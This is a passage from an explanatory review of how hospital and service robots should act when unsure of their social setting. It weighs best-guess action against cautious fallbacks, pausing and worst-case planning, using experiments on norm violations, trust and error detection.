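Which mistake is worse can even depend on what is in the packet. In the earlier table of norms, a robot could enter a patient's room when nobody answered its knock, but not an office. If it mistakes a patient's room for an office and waits outside with a vitamin tablet, little is lost. If it is carrying an urgent antibiotic, the delay may matter far more than walking in on someone in an office. A hospital therefore needs to estimate the harm from mistakes for each task as well as for each pair of settings.

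### Experiments with robots that break norms

Lost trust is the easiest of these harms to study in a laboratory, but the evidence is still limited. The literature review in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* found that almost all research on robot errors had used technical failures, and only a few studies had looked at violations of social norms.

*The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025) is a systematic review of research on norms. An earlier version, covering articles up to February 2023, appears in Lawrence's University of Waterloo master's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023). People generally rated robots that followed norms as more likeable, trustworthy and socially competent, but the results for robots that broke them were mixed. In one experiment, people preferred a robot that actively sought contact, although the general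 expectation was that it should let them make the first move. Lawrence also notes that research has concentrated on navigation and communication, with less on general conduct such as speaking loudly in a quiet place, which a robot that misreads its setting is liable to do.

Lawrence's team then ran an experiment on that kind of conduct. Sixty people, mostly in their twenties, each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The two took turns finding objects, and participants believed each object they found was worth $2. For half of them, Fetch broke four norms. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", ran over into the participant's turn, made a loud noise while other researchers were supposedly doing sensitive audio work nearby, and finally stole a cup from the participant's tray. For the other half, Fetch gave up when it couldn't reach or find an object.

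| Rating afterwards | Possible range | Fetch kept the norms | Fetch broke the norms | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot | 5–25 | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.5 |
| Discomfort | 6–30 | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.8 |
| Enjoyment | 9–45 | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.5 |
| Competence | 5–25 | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.3 |

The rise in discomfort has the strongest statistical support (p = 0.0025). The falls in trust (p = 0.046) and enjoyment (p = 0.042) only just reached significance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing six ratings. The difference in competence was not significant.

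The comparison also mixes the effect of breaking norms with the effect of winning. Fetch often won by a single object when it broke the norms, but when it kept them it could find at most three of its five objects, so the participant usually won. Some of the lost enjoyment, and perhaps some of the lost trust, may be annoyance at losing to a robot and apparently losing money as well. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment, and *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust* (2025) probably draws on it too, so these publications shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

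Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, as a control, stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more during the game and more often describe it afterwards as an agent, roughly something with its own intentions. A strong reaction in the moment therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting change in how people see the robot. Breaking norms also doesn't always make a robot seem more of an agent. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* found that people rated a robot that followed norms higher on both agency and trust.

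Mirnig and colleagues, however, found that people liked a faulty robot more than a flawless one. Forty-five people answered questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and then built things from LEGO on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors in about 12 minutes. Four were violations of social norms, such as interrupting the participant or staying silent for 15 seconds, and four were technical failures, such as getting stuck on the word "yellow". Participants rated the faulty robot's likeability at 4.30 out of 5, against 3.93 for the flawless one (p = 0.044, a medium-sized effect), and rated the two about equally intelligent. Mirnig and colleagues relate this to the pratfall effect, in which a capable person becomes more attractive after a blunder, and limit their advice to robots in non-critical settings.

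*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent and most elaborate experiment, which measured brain activity, the hormone oxytocin, self-reported trust and decisions while people talked with a Pepper robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 healthy men. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and half met one that said the same things without moving. Each man had two error-free sessions in which the robot advised him on choices such as what to take to a desert island. In a third session it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice with bad arguments.

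Once the errors began, the robot's influence on people's choices fell by more than half, and trust fell for both versions. With the expressive robot, brain regions used for thinking about other people became more active, and participants with more oxytocin trusted the robot less. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. This conclusion rests largely on correlations in exploratory analyses. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, say that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. In the main design, the errors always came last, when participants may have been tired. A check that varied the order gave only slight support for the hormone pattern, though in the same direction.

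### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably how the errors affected people. Fetch appeared to take $2 from the participant, whereas NAO's stammering harmed nobody. Fetch's remarks also made its violations look deliberate ("Don't mind if I do, haha"), while a robot stuck on one word is obviously malfunctioning. A robot that misreads a social setting falls in between, since it does the wrong thing fluently and in a way that seems deliberate.

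The errors also differed in how much people could learn from them about the robot's usefulness. Pepper gave bad advice, and people sensibly stopped following it. Most of NAO's errors did not affect whether the participant could do the LEGO tasks. The men who met Pepper had also seen it perform well twice before it failed, so they had more reason to be disappointed.

People can also like a robot without trusting it. Mirnig and colleagues describe another experiment in which people enjoyed playing against a faulty robot more but rated it less competent and less reliable. A patient could be fond of a clumsy delivery robot and still not trust it with their medical records. So the NAO and Fetch results may not conflict.

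### Why ratings can't fill in the cost table

These ratings can't go straight into a cost table, because the switch point depends on how many times worse one mistake is than another, and a rating scale has no natural zero from which to work that out. Fetch's violations raised discomfort from 11.55 to 14.80, which is 1.3 times as much counting from zero but 1.6 times as much counting from 6, the lowest possible score. The NAO result is even harder to use, because taken literally it would be a negative entry in the table, which would mean the robot should interrupt people on purpose.

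The person rating a violation may also not be the person harmed by it. In the scavenger hunt, the noise was the violation closest to a misreading, because the robot was loud in a place that called for quiet. Participants rated it as fairly severe, but on average only the two violations that affected them directly, the stolen cup and the lost time, bothered them much. The people with reason to complain about the noise would have been the audio researchers, who were fictional. In a hospital, a patient who never learns that the robot disclosed their medication will keep trusting it, even though they are harmed just as much as if they knew.

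A fall in trust can be good if a robot often misreads its social setting, because a nurse who stops trusting it and checks its deliveries will prevent some of the harm. A robot that makes serious mistakes and stays popular is more dangerous.

These experiments can only cover the less harmful outcomes in the table. Lawrence's team paid everyone the same in the end and explained the deception afterwards, and no ethics board would let researchers disclose a real patient's medication to measure the patient's distress. The four robots also broke norms because the researchers had planned it, not because they had misread their settings.

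Hospitals would do better to ask patients and office staff directly how many needlessly hushed deliveries they would accept to prevent one disclosure. People may answer inconsistently, but at p = 0.15 the robot's choice depends only on whether the answer is above or below about six. Hospitals could then use incident reports to correct the guesses, at least for the mistakes that staff notice.

### Who sets the costs

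People will disagree about the numbers. Suppose a patient rates the two mistakes at 40 and 1, while a manager who mostly hears about slow deliveries rates them at 10 and 3. Their switch points are about 0.02 and 0.23. Both would want the robot to behave as if it were in a patient's room at p = 0.45 and as if it were in an office at p = 0.01. They only need to settle their disagreement for doors where p falls between the two switch points, such as the one at 0.15.

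Designers often decide how bad each kind of mistake is without saying so. SafeDQN's designers, for instance, set penalties that made one step into a severely ill patient's area as bad as seven and a half ordinary steps. When the two people labelling the café robot's videos disagreed about when it could make its decision, Bu and colleagues used the earlier time, because they preferred a robot that acts slightly too soon to one that hesitates. In the café, 64 of the robot's 106 approaches ended with it leaving people who showed no interest, and in the other 42 someone threw something away. The operator had the robot approach busy people on purpose, which inflates the 64, but those customers might well have preferred a more hesitant robot.

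The people affected by a mistake are the best judges of how bad it is. Patients can say what a disclosure would mean to them, nurses can say how an interruption affects their work, and office staff can say how much they mind being whispered at. But none of them can say how to weigh their own trouble against everyone else's, and the owner, who has the power to decide, has an interest in fast deliveries. A committee that includes patients and ward staff seems better placed to make that decision than the engineering team.

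Some patients will say that no number of smooth deliveries makes up for one disclosure. A hospital can respect this by banning the robot from reading out drug names, however likely it is that the robot is in an office, and it would lose very little. It can't use a ban to prevent every serious harm, because a ban on waking patients, for example, would keep the robot silent beside someone who has stopped breathing.

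## The case for acting on the best guess

Few of a delivery robot's decisions could reveal anyone's medication. It mostly chooses which side of a corridor to keep to, how far to stay from people or where to wait, and it can usually correct a poor choice a moment later. For decisions like these, there is a good case for assuming the most likely setting and continuing with the delivery.

If a robot's classifier is right 94 per cent of the time and the robot asks someone to confirm every label, it will ask about 16 needless questions for each one that catches an error. In an emergency department, where staff are already interrupted every few minutes, those questions could easily do more harm than the error. Ayub and Wagner limited how many questions their Pepper robot could ask because they feared it would annoy people.

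Hesitating also has drawbacks. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) gives sudden stops and turns away from the goal as examples of robot behaviour that people see as incompetent. A robot that halts in a corridor whenever its classifier is uncertain also blocks the way. If nurses have to come out and fetch the medication from it, the robot saves them little or no work.

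### A robot that chooses its own norms

Banisetty, Rajamohan and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach To Multi-Context Socially-Aware Navigation*, built a robot that acts on its best guess throughout. The wheeled Pioneer robot has a camera, a laser scanner and two classifiers. A neural network sorts camera images into art gallery, hallway, vending machine and "other". A second, simpler classifier uses the laser scanner to find where people are standing and decide whether they form a queue or a conversational group. The resulting label determines which social objectives the robot's planner pursues.

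| Setting | Sensor | Social objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Camera | Respect personal space, keep to the right |
| Art gallery | Camera | Respect personal space, stay out of the gap between a viewer and a picture |
| Queue | Laser | Respect personal space, join the end of the line |
| Conversational group | Laser | Respect personal space, stay out of the middle, take a place on the edge |

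When the label is "other", the robot falls back on ordinary navigation with no social objectives.

The planner simulates a range of speeds and directions a short way ahead, discards any that end in a collision, scores the rest on the objectives for the current label, and picks the best. It repeats the scoring from scratch at every time step, as Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Socially-Aware Navigation*, which covers the planner in more detail. A wrong guess therefore does little harm, because it steers the robot only while the wrong label lasts, and the robot avoids collisions whatever the label is.

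The researchers collected 4,773 images from the internet. They trained the network on 3,279, used 1,094 for validation and kept 400 for a final test. The network labelled 94.33 per cent of the validation images correctly. On the final test, it correctly labelled 99 per cent of the galleries, 95 per cent of the hallways, 97 per cent of the vending machines and 92 per cent of the "other" images.

They then tried it on 60 images from their own campus. It recognised 14 of 15 art galleries (93.33 per cent), all 33 hallways (100 per cent) and 11 of 12 vending machines (91.66 per cent). Judging by the precision figures, the network labelled one of the two images it got wrong a hallway and the other "other". But the samples are small, so one more error on the vending machines would have lowered that figure to 83 per cent.

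The laser classifier relies partly on how round a group is. It treats the people as corners of a polygon with area A and perimeter P, and computes

$$C = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

The first measure scores how close a group's arrangement is to a circle. A perfect circle scores 1, three people at the corners of an equilateral triangle score 0.60, and a straight queue scores 0. Using this score and a second measure of how well the people fit a line, the classifier correctly sorted all 341 samples, some of which were simulated. But it could choose between only two labels, so it would probably classify three relatives around a hospital bed as a conversational group, and the robot might try to join them.

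Finally, the robot drove itself through all four settings in the table. It kept out of the space between a viewer and an artwork, and it went to the end of a three-person queue, whereas a conventional planner's route would have cut in. These were demonstrations, and Banisetty and colleagues report neither a success rate over repeated runs nor ratings from the people the robot met.

### Steadying a label that flickers

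On video, the network's label kept flickering, so the researchers had the robot act on a rolling average of the probabilities from the most recent frames. This keeps one odd frame from changing the robot's behaviour but, like any smoothing, delays its response to a real change.

Banisetty and colleagues don't give the length of their averaging window, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames a second and the robot averages the last 20. In a hallway, each frame gives "hallway" 0.9 and "art gallery" 0.1. A single bad frame with those numbers reversed moves the average by only 0.04. Now the robot enters a gallery, and every new frame gives "art gallery" 0.9. After k frames in the gallery, the average for "art gallery" is

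$$\frac{0.9k + 0.1(20-k)}{20} = 0.1 + 0.04k$$

The gallery's average score passes 0.5 at the eleventh frame, so the robot changes its label 1.1 seconds late. At half a metre per second, it has by then travelled about half a metre into the gallery while still following hallway norms. If the gallery is hard to recognise and scores only 0.6 in each frame, the change takes 17 frames.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from frame to frame. If a curtain hides the bed, the robot sees an office in every frame, and the average is just as wrong. The claim that misreadings pass in a moment is therefore true only of errors that vary between frames, because a misreading with a steady cause lasts until the robot gets a different view.

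Banisetty and Feil-Seifer (2018), in *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation*, suggested another way to handle an uncertain label: weight each objective by the probability of its setting. At the entrance to the gallery, the robot would keep somewhat to the right and give the pictures some room. This works because a path can partly satisfy both objectives, but a robot can't compromise between reading a drug's name aloud and keeping it private.

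### When a fraction of a second matters

In one test, a conversational group rearranged itself into a queue, and the robot's label wavered during the change. Banisetty and colleagues argue that a misclassification lasting a fraction of a second should not affect the planner's overall social performance. This is plausible for a path, since a robot moving at half a metre per second covers only 17 centimetres in a third of a second, and then the planner chooses again. But the test doesn't confirm it, because a person was driving the robot by remote control, so the wrong objectives were logged but never affected its movement.

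Even in choosing a path, a robot can make a mistake it can't undo. Banisetty and Feil-Seifer quote someone from Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital study describing the delivery robot: "I've already been clipped by it. It does hurt."

The argument for acting on the best guess is weak for speech. Saying the name of a drug takes about a second, so the robot can do harm even if its label for the setting is wrong only when it starts to speak. A camera needs even less time, since a single frame is a photograph. The robot can delete the picture if it hasn't sent it anywhere, but the person has still been photographed. It can also back out of a room, but it may already have entered while a patient was being washed.

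Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, studied how people react when a robot says something private in front of someone else. Forty adults took a short Japanese lesson from a robot tutor while another person sat about two metres away. The robot gave everyone the same two scripted jibes about their pronunciation and handwriting. For half the participants, it spoke the jibes aloud. For the other half, it looked around, turned its screen away from the bystander and displayed the words silently.

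People who got the silent version rated the robot's awareness of privacy at 5.84 out of 7, compared with 3.36 among those who got the spoken version. They also rated its social competence higher (4.85 compared with 3.53) and reported less embarrassment (2.75 compared with 3.85), though the difference in embarrassment could easily be due to chance. The researchers assigned people to the two versions alternately rather than at random, and several participants objected to the jibes as rude however the robot delivered them.

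The tutor also used smoothing well. Before giving the feedback, it counted a bystander as present only after detecting someone in three consecutive frames. A short delay does little harm before the robot speaks.

### Settings the robot was never taught

The campus test contained no "other" images. Banisetty and colleagues left them out because they regard "other" as a placeholder for everything the robot hasn't learned. They note that in such cases the planner can use default objectives, which are safe but probably not ideal. The result of 58 out of 60 therefore measures the robot's accuracy in three kinds of place it had already learned, and doesn't show whether it could detect that it was somewhere new.

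The 92 per cent score on "other" images from the internet doesn't settle this either. Those images showed kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms, the same kinds of room used as "other" examples in training. A chapel resembles none of them, and the network could easily mistake its aisle for a hallway.

A classifier's accuracy is measured on the settings in its test, and a hospital has many more than three, which weakens the claim that recognition is usually right. Today's vision-language models can name far more settings, but that alone doesn't mean they can detect their own mistakes.

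### Act, watch and repair

Defenders of acting on the best guess can accept all this and make a narrower proposal. The robot would act on its guess only when it can undo the action, and would then keep watching and repair any mistake. Zhang and colleagues similarly want a robot to finish its checks before it commits to anything irreversible or unsafe. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which actions count as reversible.

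The best support for the proposal comes from research on conversation. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) had 21 people plan for survival in a desert and discuss capital punishment with a talkative robot. When someone spoke over the robot, a language model guessed whether the person was agreeing, helping, asking for clarification or trying to take over. The robot then carried on, answered or stopped, depending on the guess.

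The model guessed correctly in 44 of the 55 cases that reached it (80 per cent), while the robot handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully (94 per cent). Part of the gap comes from easy cases that needed no guess, such as people calling the robot by name to make it stop. Several wrong guesses were also harmless. For instance, when the robot mistook an attempt to change the subject for a request for clarification, it still answered the question. In four cases the robot wrongly kept talking, but each time the person tried again and succeeded on the second attempt. A wrong guess delayed the person by a few seconds, and they were there to correct it.

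Cao and colleagues calculate that a robot that always stopped when interrupted would have handled only 85 per cent of the same interruptions. That figure is probably too low, because they count stopping for a murmur of agreement as a failure, yet scored it as a success the two times their own robot did it. The experiment is strong evidence against ignoring interruptions, which would have handled 27 per cent, but much weaker evidence against always stopping.

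### Noticing a mistake from people's reactions

People don't always report a robot's mistakes, so the robot may have to notice them from people's faces or remarks. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, tested a robot arm that does this. Twenty-eight people built a bench with the arm and had it pack boxes, and it made planned errors, such as fetching the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in with the office supplies. For half the participants, the arm waited until they reported an error. For the other half, it also monitored their facial expressions and listened for remarks like "you missed it".

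The arm paused only if software classified more than half of a four-second window as a possible reaction, so a single grimace wasn't enough. The arm also had to be moving or to have moved within the past three seconds. After pausing, it asked a neutral question, such as whether everything was going according to plan. If the person said no, it apologised and corrected the error.

| | Waited for a report | Also monitored reactions |
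|---|---|---|
| Average delay, building the bench | 11.22 seconds | 8.98 seconds |
| Errors caught, building the bench | 100% | 100% |
| Average delay, packing | 6.74 seconds | 4.78 seconds |
| Errors caught, packing | 91.7% | 100% |

The monitoring robot was about two seconds faster in both tasks, although people still had to report most of the errors themselves while building the bench. People were more satisfied with how it handled errors (a median of 6.25 out of 7, against 5). They also welcomed its questions when nothing had gone wrong, which suggests that people don't mind a robot's questions, at least when they are already working with it. One participant reported an error only because the robot asked.

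Nine seconds is soon enough to swap a pipe, but in that time a delivery robot moving at half a metre per second could travel four and a half metres into a patient's room and read the whole label aloud.

Outside the laboratory, reactions are slower and harder to interpret. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 customers. Customers visibly reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but on average the reaction came 18.81 seconds after they could first have noticed the error. The times varied widely, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average.

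Smiling was the most common reaction to errors but one of the least informative. People smiled after 60 per cent of the errors, but they also smiled in 62 per cent of visits when no error was happening. People grimaced only after errors, but after just 21 per cent of them. Researchers identified these reactions from recordings, with far more time and context than a robot would have.

This is difficult for software even with clear video of a face. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) asked teams to tell from webcam recordings whether someone was watching a failure or an uneventful scene. The organisers' own model scored 0.502 on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely better than chance. But the three teams that entered all beat the organisers' models on at least one task.

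*REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with people using a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies, in a laboratory and a hospital. Its model scored 0.80 at separating behaviour before a failure from behaviour after it, partly by tracking how each person had reacted in earlier trials. The model's estimate of when the failure happened was typically off by about three seconds. Choosing the right repair was harder. Even with a transcript and the type of failure, a language model suggested repairs that matched people's preferences with a score of only 0.32.

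None of these robots had misread its setting, and a misreading would make repair even harder. Stiber, Taylor and Huang programmed the corrections in advance, so their robot had one ready when it detected that something was wrong. The delivery robot can learn much less from a frown, which could mean that it is too loud, too close or in the wrong room. If a patient is trying to sleep, an apology at normal volume won't help.

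A robot can't always tell from people's reactions that it has made a mistake. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) catalogued 414 errors by conversational robots, including interruptions and failures to respond, and found that some drew no reaction, even in one-to-one conversation. In a hospital, a robot may name a patient's drug in front of a visitor while the patient is asleep, and the visitor may show no sign that anything is wrong.

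## The case for cautious fallback behaviour

A robot can't repair a mistake it never notices, so it has to try not to make it. A *cautious fallback* is behaviour chosen to be acceptable, or at least not seriously wrong, in every setting the robot considers plausible. One example is whispering and keeping a drug's name private, which is right in a patient's room and only a little odd in an office.

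Designers can build in this kind of caution in several ways. The robot can pause or withdraw when it is uncertain about the setting. It can carry on but do only what would be acceptable in every plausible setting. Or people can decide in advance which norms apply in which places, and keep the robot out of all others.

### What a pause costs

Pausing is the easiest fallback to build because it doesn't require the robot to know any norms. It works well when the robot's doubt is likely to clear up soon, for instance because a nurse is about to draw back the curtain, and when nobody is waiting for the packet it is carrying.

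With the costs used earlier for the delivery robot, a pause that costs 1 in either room is the best choice when the probability p of a patient's room is between 0.05 and 0.5. But if the packet holds an urgent antibiotic, the delay harms the patient. Suppose that a pause then costs 6 in a patient's room and still 1 in an office. Its expected cost is

$$6p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 5p$$

Office behaviour costs 20p, which is more than this when p is above 1/15. Patient-room behaviour costs 2(1 − p), which is more when p is below 1/7. The range in which pausing is best has shrunk a great deal:

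| Delivery | Cost of pausing in a patient's room | Cost of pausing in an office | Pausing is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 1 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Urgent | 6 | 1 | 0.07 and 0.14 |
| Very urgent | 10 or more | 1 | never |

At a door where p is 0.15, the robot should pause with a routine packet but go in quietly with an urgent one, though only by a small margin (1.70 for entering against 1.75 for pausing). Where p is 0.45, the robot is far less sure which room it faces, but pausing with the urgent antibiotic is clearly wrong (3.25 against 1.1 for entering). More doubt doesn't always strengthen the case for waiting, because waiting is more likely to hurt someone when a patient is more likely to be behind the door.

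Pausing also becomes a worse choice the longer it lasts. If each minute of delay in a patient's room adds 1 to the penalty, a pause that will probably last ten minutes is never the best choice. A robot that pauses therefore needs a time limit and something to do when the limit is reached, such as going in quietly.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a crash-cart robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where getting there matters more than politeness. It also describes cars meeting at a four-way junction, where long delays can occur if every driver is cautious. A robot and a nurse who each wait for the other at a narrow door have the same problem. One of them has to take the initiative, and the paper suggests that the robot can do this politely, for instance by proposing that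 a person enter the lift first.

### Safe stops for cars and humanoids

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have thought about safe stops for longer, and their experience is a useful analogy, although it concerns crashes more than social mistakes. A *minimal risk condition* is, roughly, a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Stopping on a hard shoulder is usually a sensible precaution, but stopping in a junction, as stalled robotaxis have done, creates a new hazard.

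UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. UN working papers now tend to use the term "mitigated" risk condition, and UNECE's draft amendment *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the newer wording in one table. The newer word fits better because a stop can reduce the risk without minimising it.

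The engineering body SAE identified a gap in the reporting requirements of the draft rules. According to its *ADS* (2026), the draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach, but not when it stopped successfully in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others while stopping. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop. A hospital could easily make the same mistake if its incident log counted only failures to stop, because a robot that stopped promptly but blocked the door of a resuscitation room would be recorded as a success.

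Even switching off a humanoid robot can be dangerous, because a robot on two legs has to keep balancing, while a wheeled delivery robot stays upright without power. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms and warn that a humanoid that fails badly is likely to fall on whatever is beneath it, including toddlers and elderly people. Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

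Wheeled mobile robots usually keep people safe by stopping whenever someone comes close, a method that doesn't suit humanoids well either. According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, a humanoid's main value lies in touching things. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed. A robot that froze partway through would leave the person half out of bed, so its fallback would have to be finishing the movement or lowering them again.

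Standards bodies are working on parts of this. Tech Briefs describes ISO 25785-1, a standard in development for robots that balance actively, and Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, calls for new tests of stability and of how robots fall. ISO is also updating its 12-year-old safety requirements for personal care robots. The proposed update covers hazards, risk assessment and different use scenarios, but includes no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore list "robot stops in the wrong place" as a hazard, but the standard would not specify how long a stop may last or how to test for one.

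No behaviour is cautious in every setting. Silence is wrong beside a patient who has stopped breathing, and standing still gets in the way when an emergency team needs to pass, so a designer can only choose a fallback for a particular task and list of plausible settings.

### Doing only what every plausible setting permits

The second design makes that list explicit. Let P(s) be the probability of setting s, and let Perm(s) be the set of actions that s permits or requires. The designer chooses a threshold τ, and the robot considers only the actions in

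$$A_\tau = \bigcap_{s:\,P(s)\ge\tau} \mathrm{Perm}(s)$$

The cautious fallback permits only actions that are acceptable in every setting with a probability of at least τ. The table applies this rule to the six actions from the earlier comparison of an office and a patient's room. The last two settings in the table are invented additions.

| Settings the robot considers plausible | Actions it may still take |
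|---|---|
| Office | Speak at normal volume, read out the label, announce itself, wait beside the door |
| Office or patient's room | Announce itself, wait beside the door |
| Also a chapel during prayers | Wait beside the door |
| Also a resuscitation room that needs its doorway clear | None |

Adding a setting can remove actions from the intersection but never add any. If each setting permitted a random 80 per cent of the robot's actions, five settings would leave about 33 per cent and ten would leave about 11 per cent. Real settings share many of their rules, so the loss should be slower. But in the picture survey by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, scenes averaged between four and five bans of their own.

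The threshold stops unlikely settings from blocking everything, but it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. If τ is 0.2, the robot disregards a 15 per cent chance that it is in a patient's room and may read out the drug's name. To protect the name as well as the earlier costs suggest, τ would have to be about 0.03. But then a 4 per cent chance that the room is an office would stop the robot from entering when nobody answers its knock, even if it is carrying an urgent antibiotic and is 96 per cent sure that a patient is inside.

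A designer can fix this by giving each action its own threshold, low for disclosing a drug and higher for entering a room. Setting those thresholds sensibly requires the same judgements about harm as filling in a cost table. The intersection is still easier to inspect, because a ward manager can read the list of remaining actions and object to one without doing arithmetic.

Permissions are also only half of the problem, since a robot that does nothing forbidden can still neglect a duty. To satisfy every plausible setting, it would also have to do everything in

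$$D_\tau = \bigcup_{s:\,P(s)\ge\tau} \mathrm{Req}(s)$$

where Req(s) is the set of actions that s requires. Duties from different settings add up, while permissions shrink. A patient's room requires the robot to announce itself, and a chapel during prayers forbids it, so if both are plausible, the robot may break a norm whether it speaks or not. The same happens with someone who may be asleep or may be unconscious. The intersection rule offers no answer here, and the robot has to compare the harms or find out more.

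Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving the robot more options. A delivery robot could announce itself with a short message on a dim screen, silently, as the language tutor delivered its criticism. That would probably be acceptable in a chapel and might satisfy a patient who is awake, but it wouldn't alert one who is asleep or can't see the screen.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds run into a similar difficulty. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every way forward unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, although there is usually a way through.

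One cause is uncertainty that grows with time. A planner predicts the region each person might occupy, and that region widens the further ahead it looks. In the simplest case, if each time step adds 0.04 square metres of variance to someone's position along a line, the standard deviation is 0.2 metres after one step and 1 metre after 25. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that these overly cautious predictions can together block every movement the robot might make. A route is open only if it avoids all the predicted regions, so each extra person leaves fewer open routes, just as each extra setting leaves fewer permitted actions.

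Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that better predictions are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Suppose the planner knows exactly where everyone is going to walk, and several people are approaching shoulder to shoulder. Their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them or stop, even if they would have let it through. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed leaves this out.

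Trautman tested robot planners in a university dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room took such an evasive route that it hit a wall. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and a robot relying on its own sensors wouldn't have that information. Still, the comparison shows that expecting no cooperation from people isn't necessarily the safest policy.

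Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) later reduced freezing with *Frozone*, which predicts where pedestrians are likely to hem the robot in and steers it away from that area early. They report that this cut the rate of freezing by more than 80 per cent in challenging scenarios. A delivery robot could similarly choose a route with fewer ambiguous doors, or arrive when a nurse is normally there.

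The analogy with social norms holds in one respect that matters for design. Perfect recognition doesn't help a robot when the duties in its setting conflict, just as perfect prediction doesn't open a path through a row of people. The analogy is weaker on cooperation, because an office worker can make allowances for a robot that is too quiet, much as a pedestrian steps aside, but a sleeping patient can't do the same for one that is too loud. Designers can therefore relax the intersection rule for minor lapses among people who are awake and able to object, and keep it strict around everyone else.

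### Planning for the worst

In an unfamiliar setting, the robot may have neither a list of permitted actions nor a cost table. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this problem with a simulated robot on a grid. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. To score the robot's behaviour, the designer writes a formula, called a reward function, with only dirt, grass and targets in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer forgot to account for.

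The method treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. There was no lava in the training world, so any score for lava would have produced the same good behaviour there. Suppose that scores of +1, 0 and −1 are equally likely. Their average is 0, and a robot that maximises its average reward will take a short cut across the lava as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route ξ that does best under the least favourable scores:

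$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here φ(ξ) describes what the route passes over, and w is one of the plausible sets of scores. In the example, the robot treats lava as scoring −1 and goes around it, although nobody told it to.

To judge which outcome is worst, the robot needs a point of comparison. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to zero under every set of scores, the robot tends to stay where it is when the scores are very uncertain. If the zero point is instead the average mix of terrain from training, the robot tries to keep to what it knows. This second choice did best in the researchers' comparison, which they attributed to the similarity between the test and training worlds. It would probably make a delivery robot back out of a chapel into the corridor, whereas the first choice would leave the robot standing among the pews.

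The robot had much more trouble avoiding lava when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target, which gave the robot a reason to go there. A hospital robot that passes only its most likely label to the planner has the same weakness.

The simulated world was very simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a broader limitation: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. In a hospital, it might avoid a new treatment room where a patient is waiting for the packet. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

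Worst-case planning also ignores probabilities, which makes it a poor rule when the robot has good estimates of them. In the earlier example of the patient lying very still, the worst case is 3 for sounding the alarm and 300 for leaving quietly. The robot would therefore sound the alarm beside every sleeping patient, even if the chance of an emergency were one in a million.

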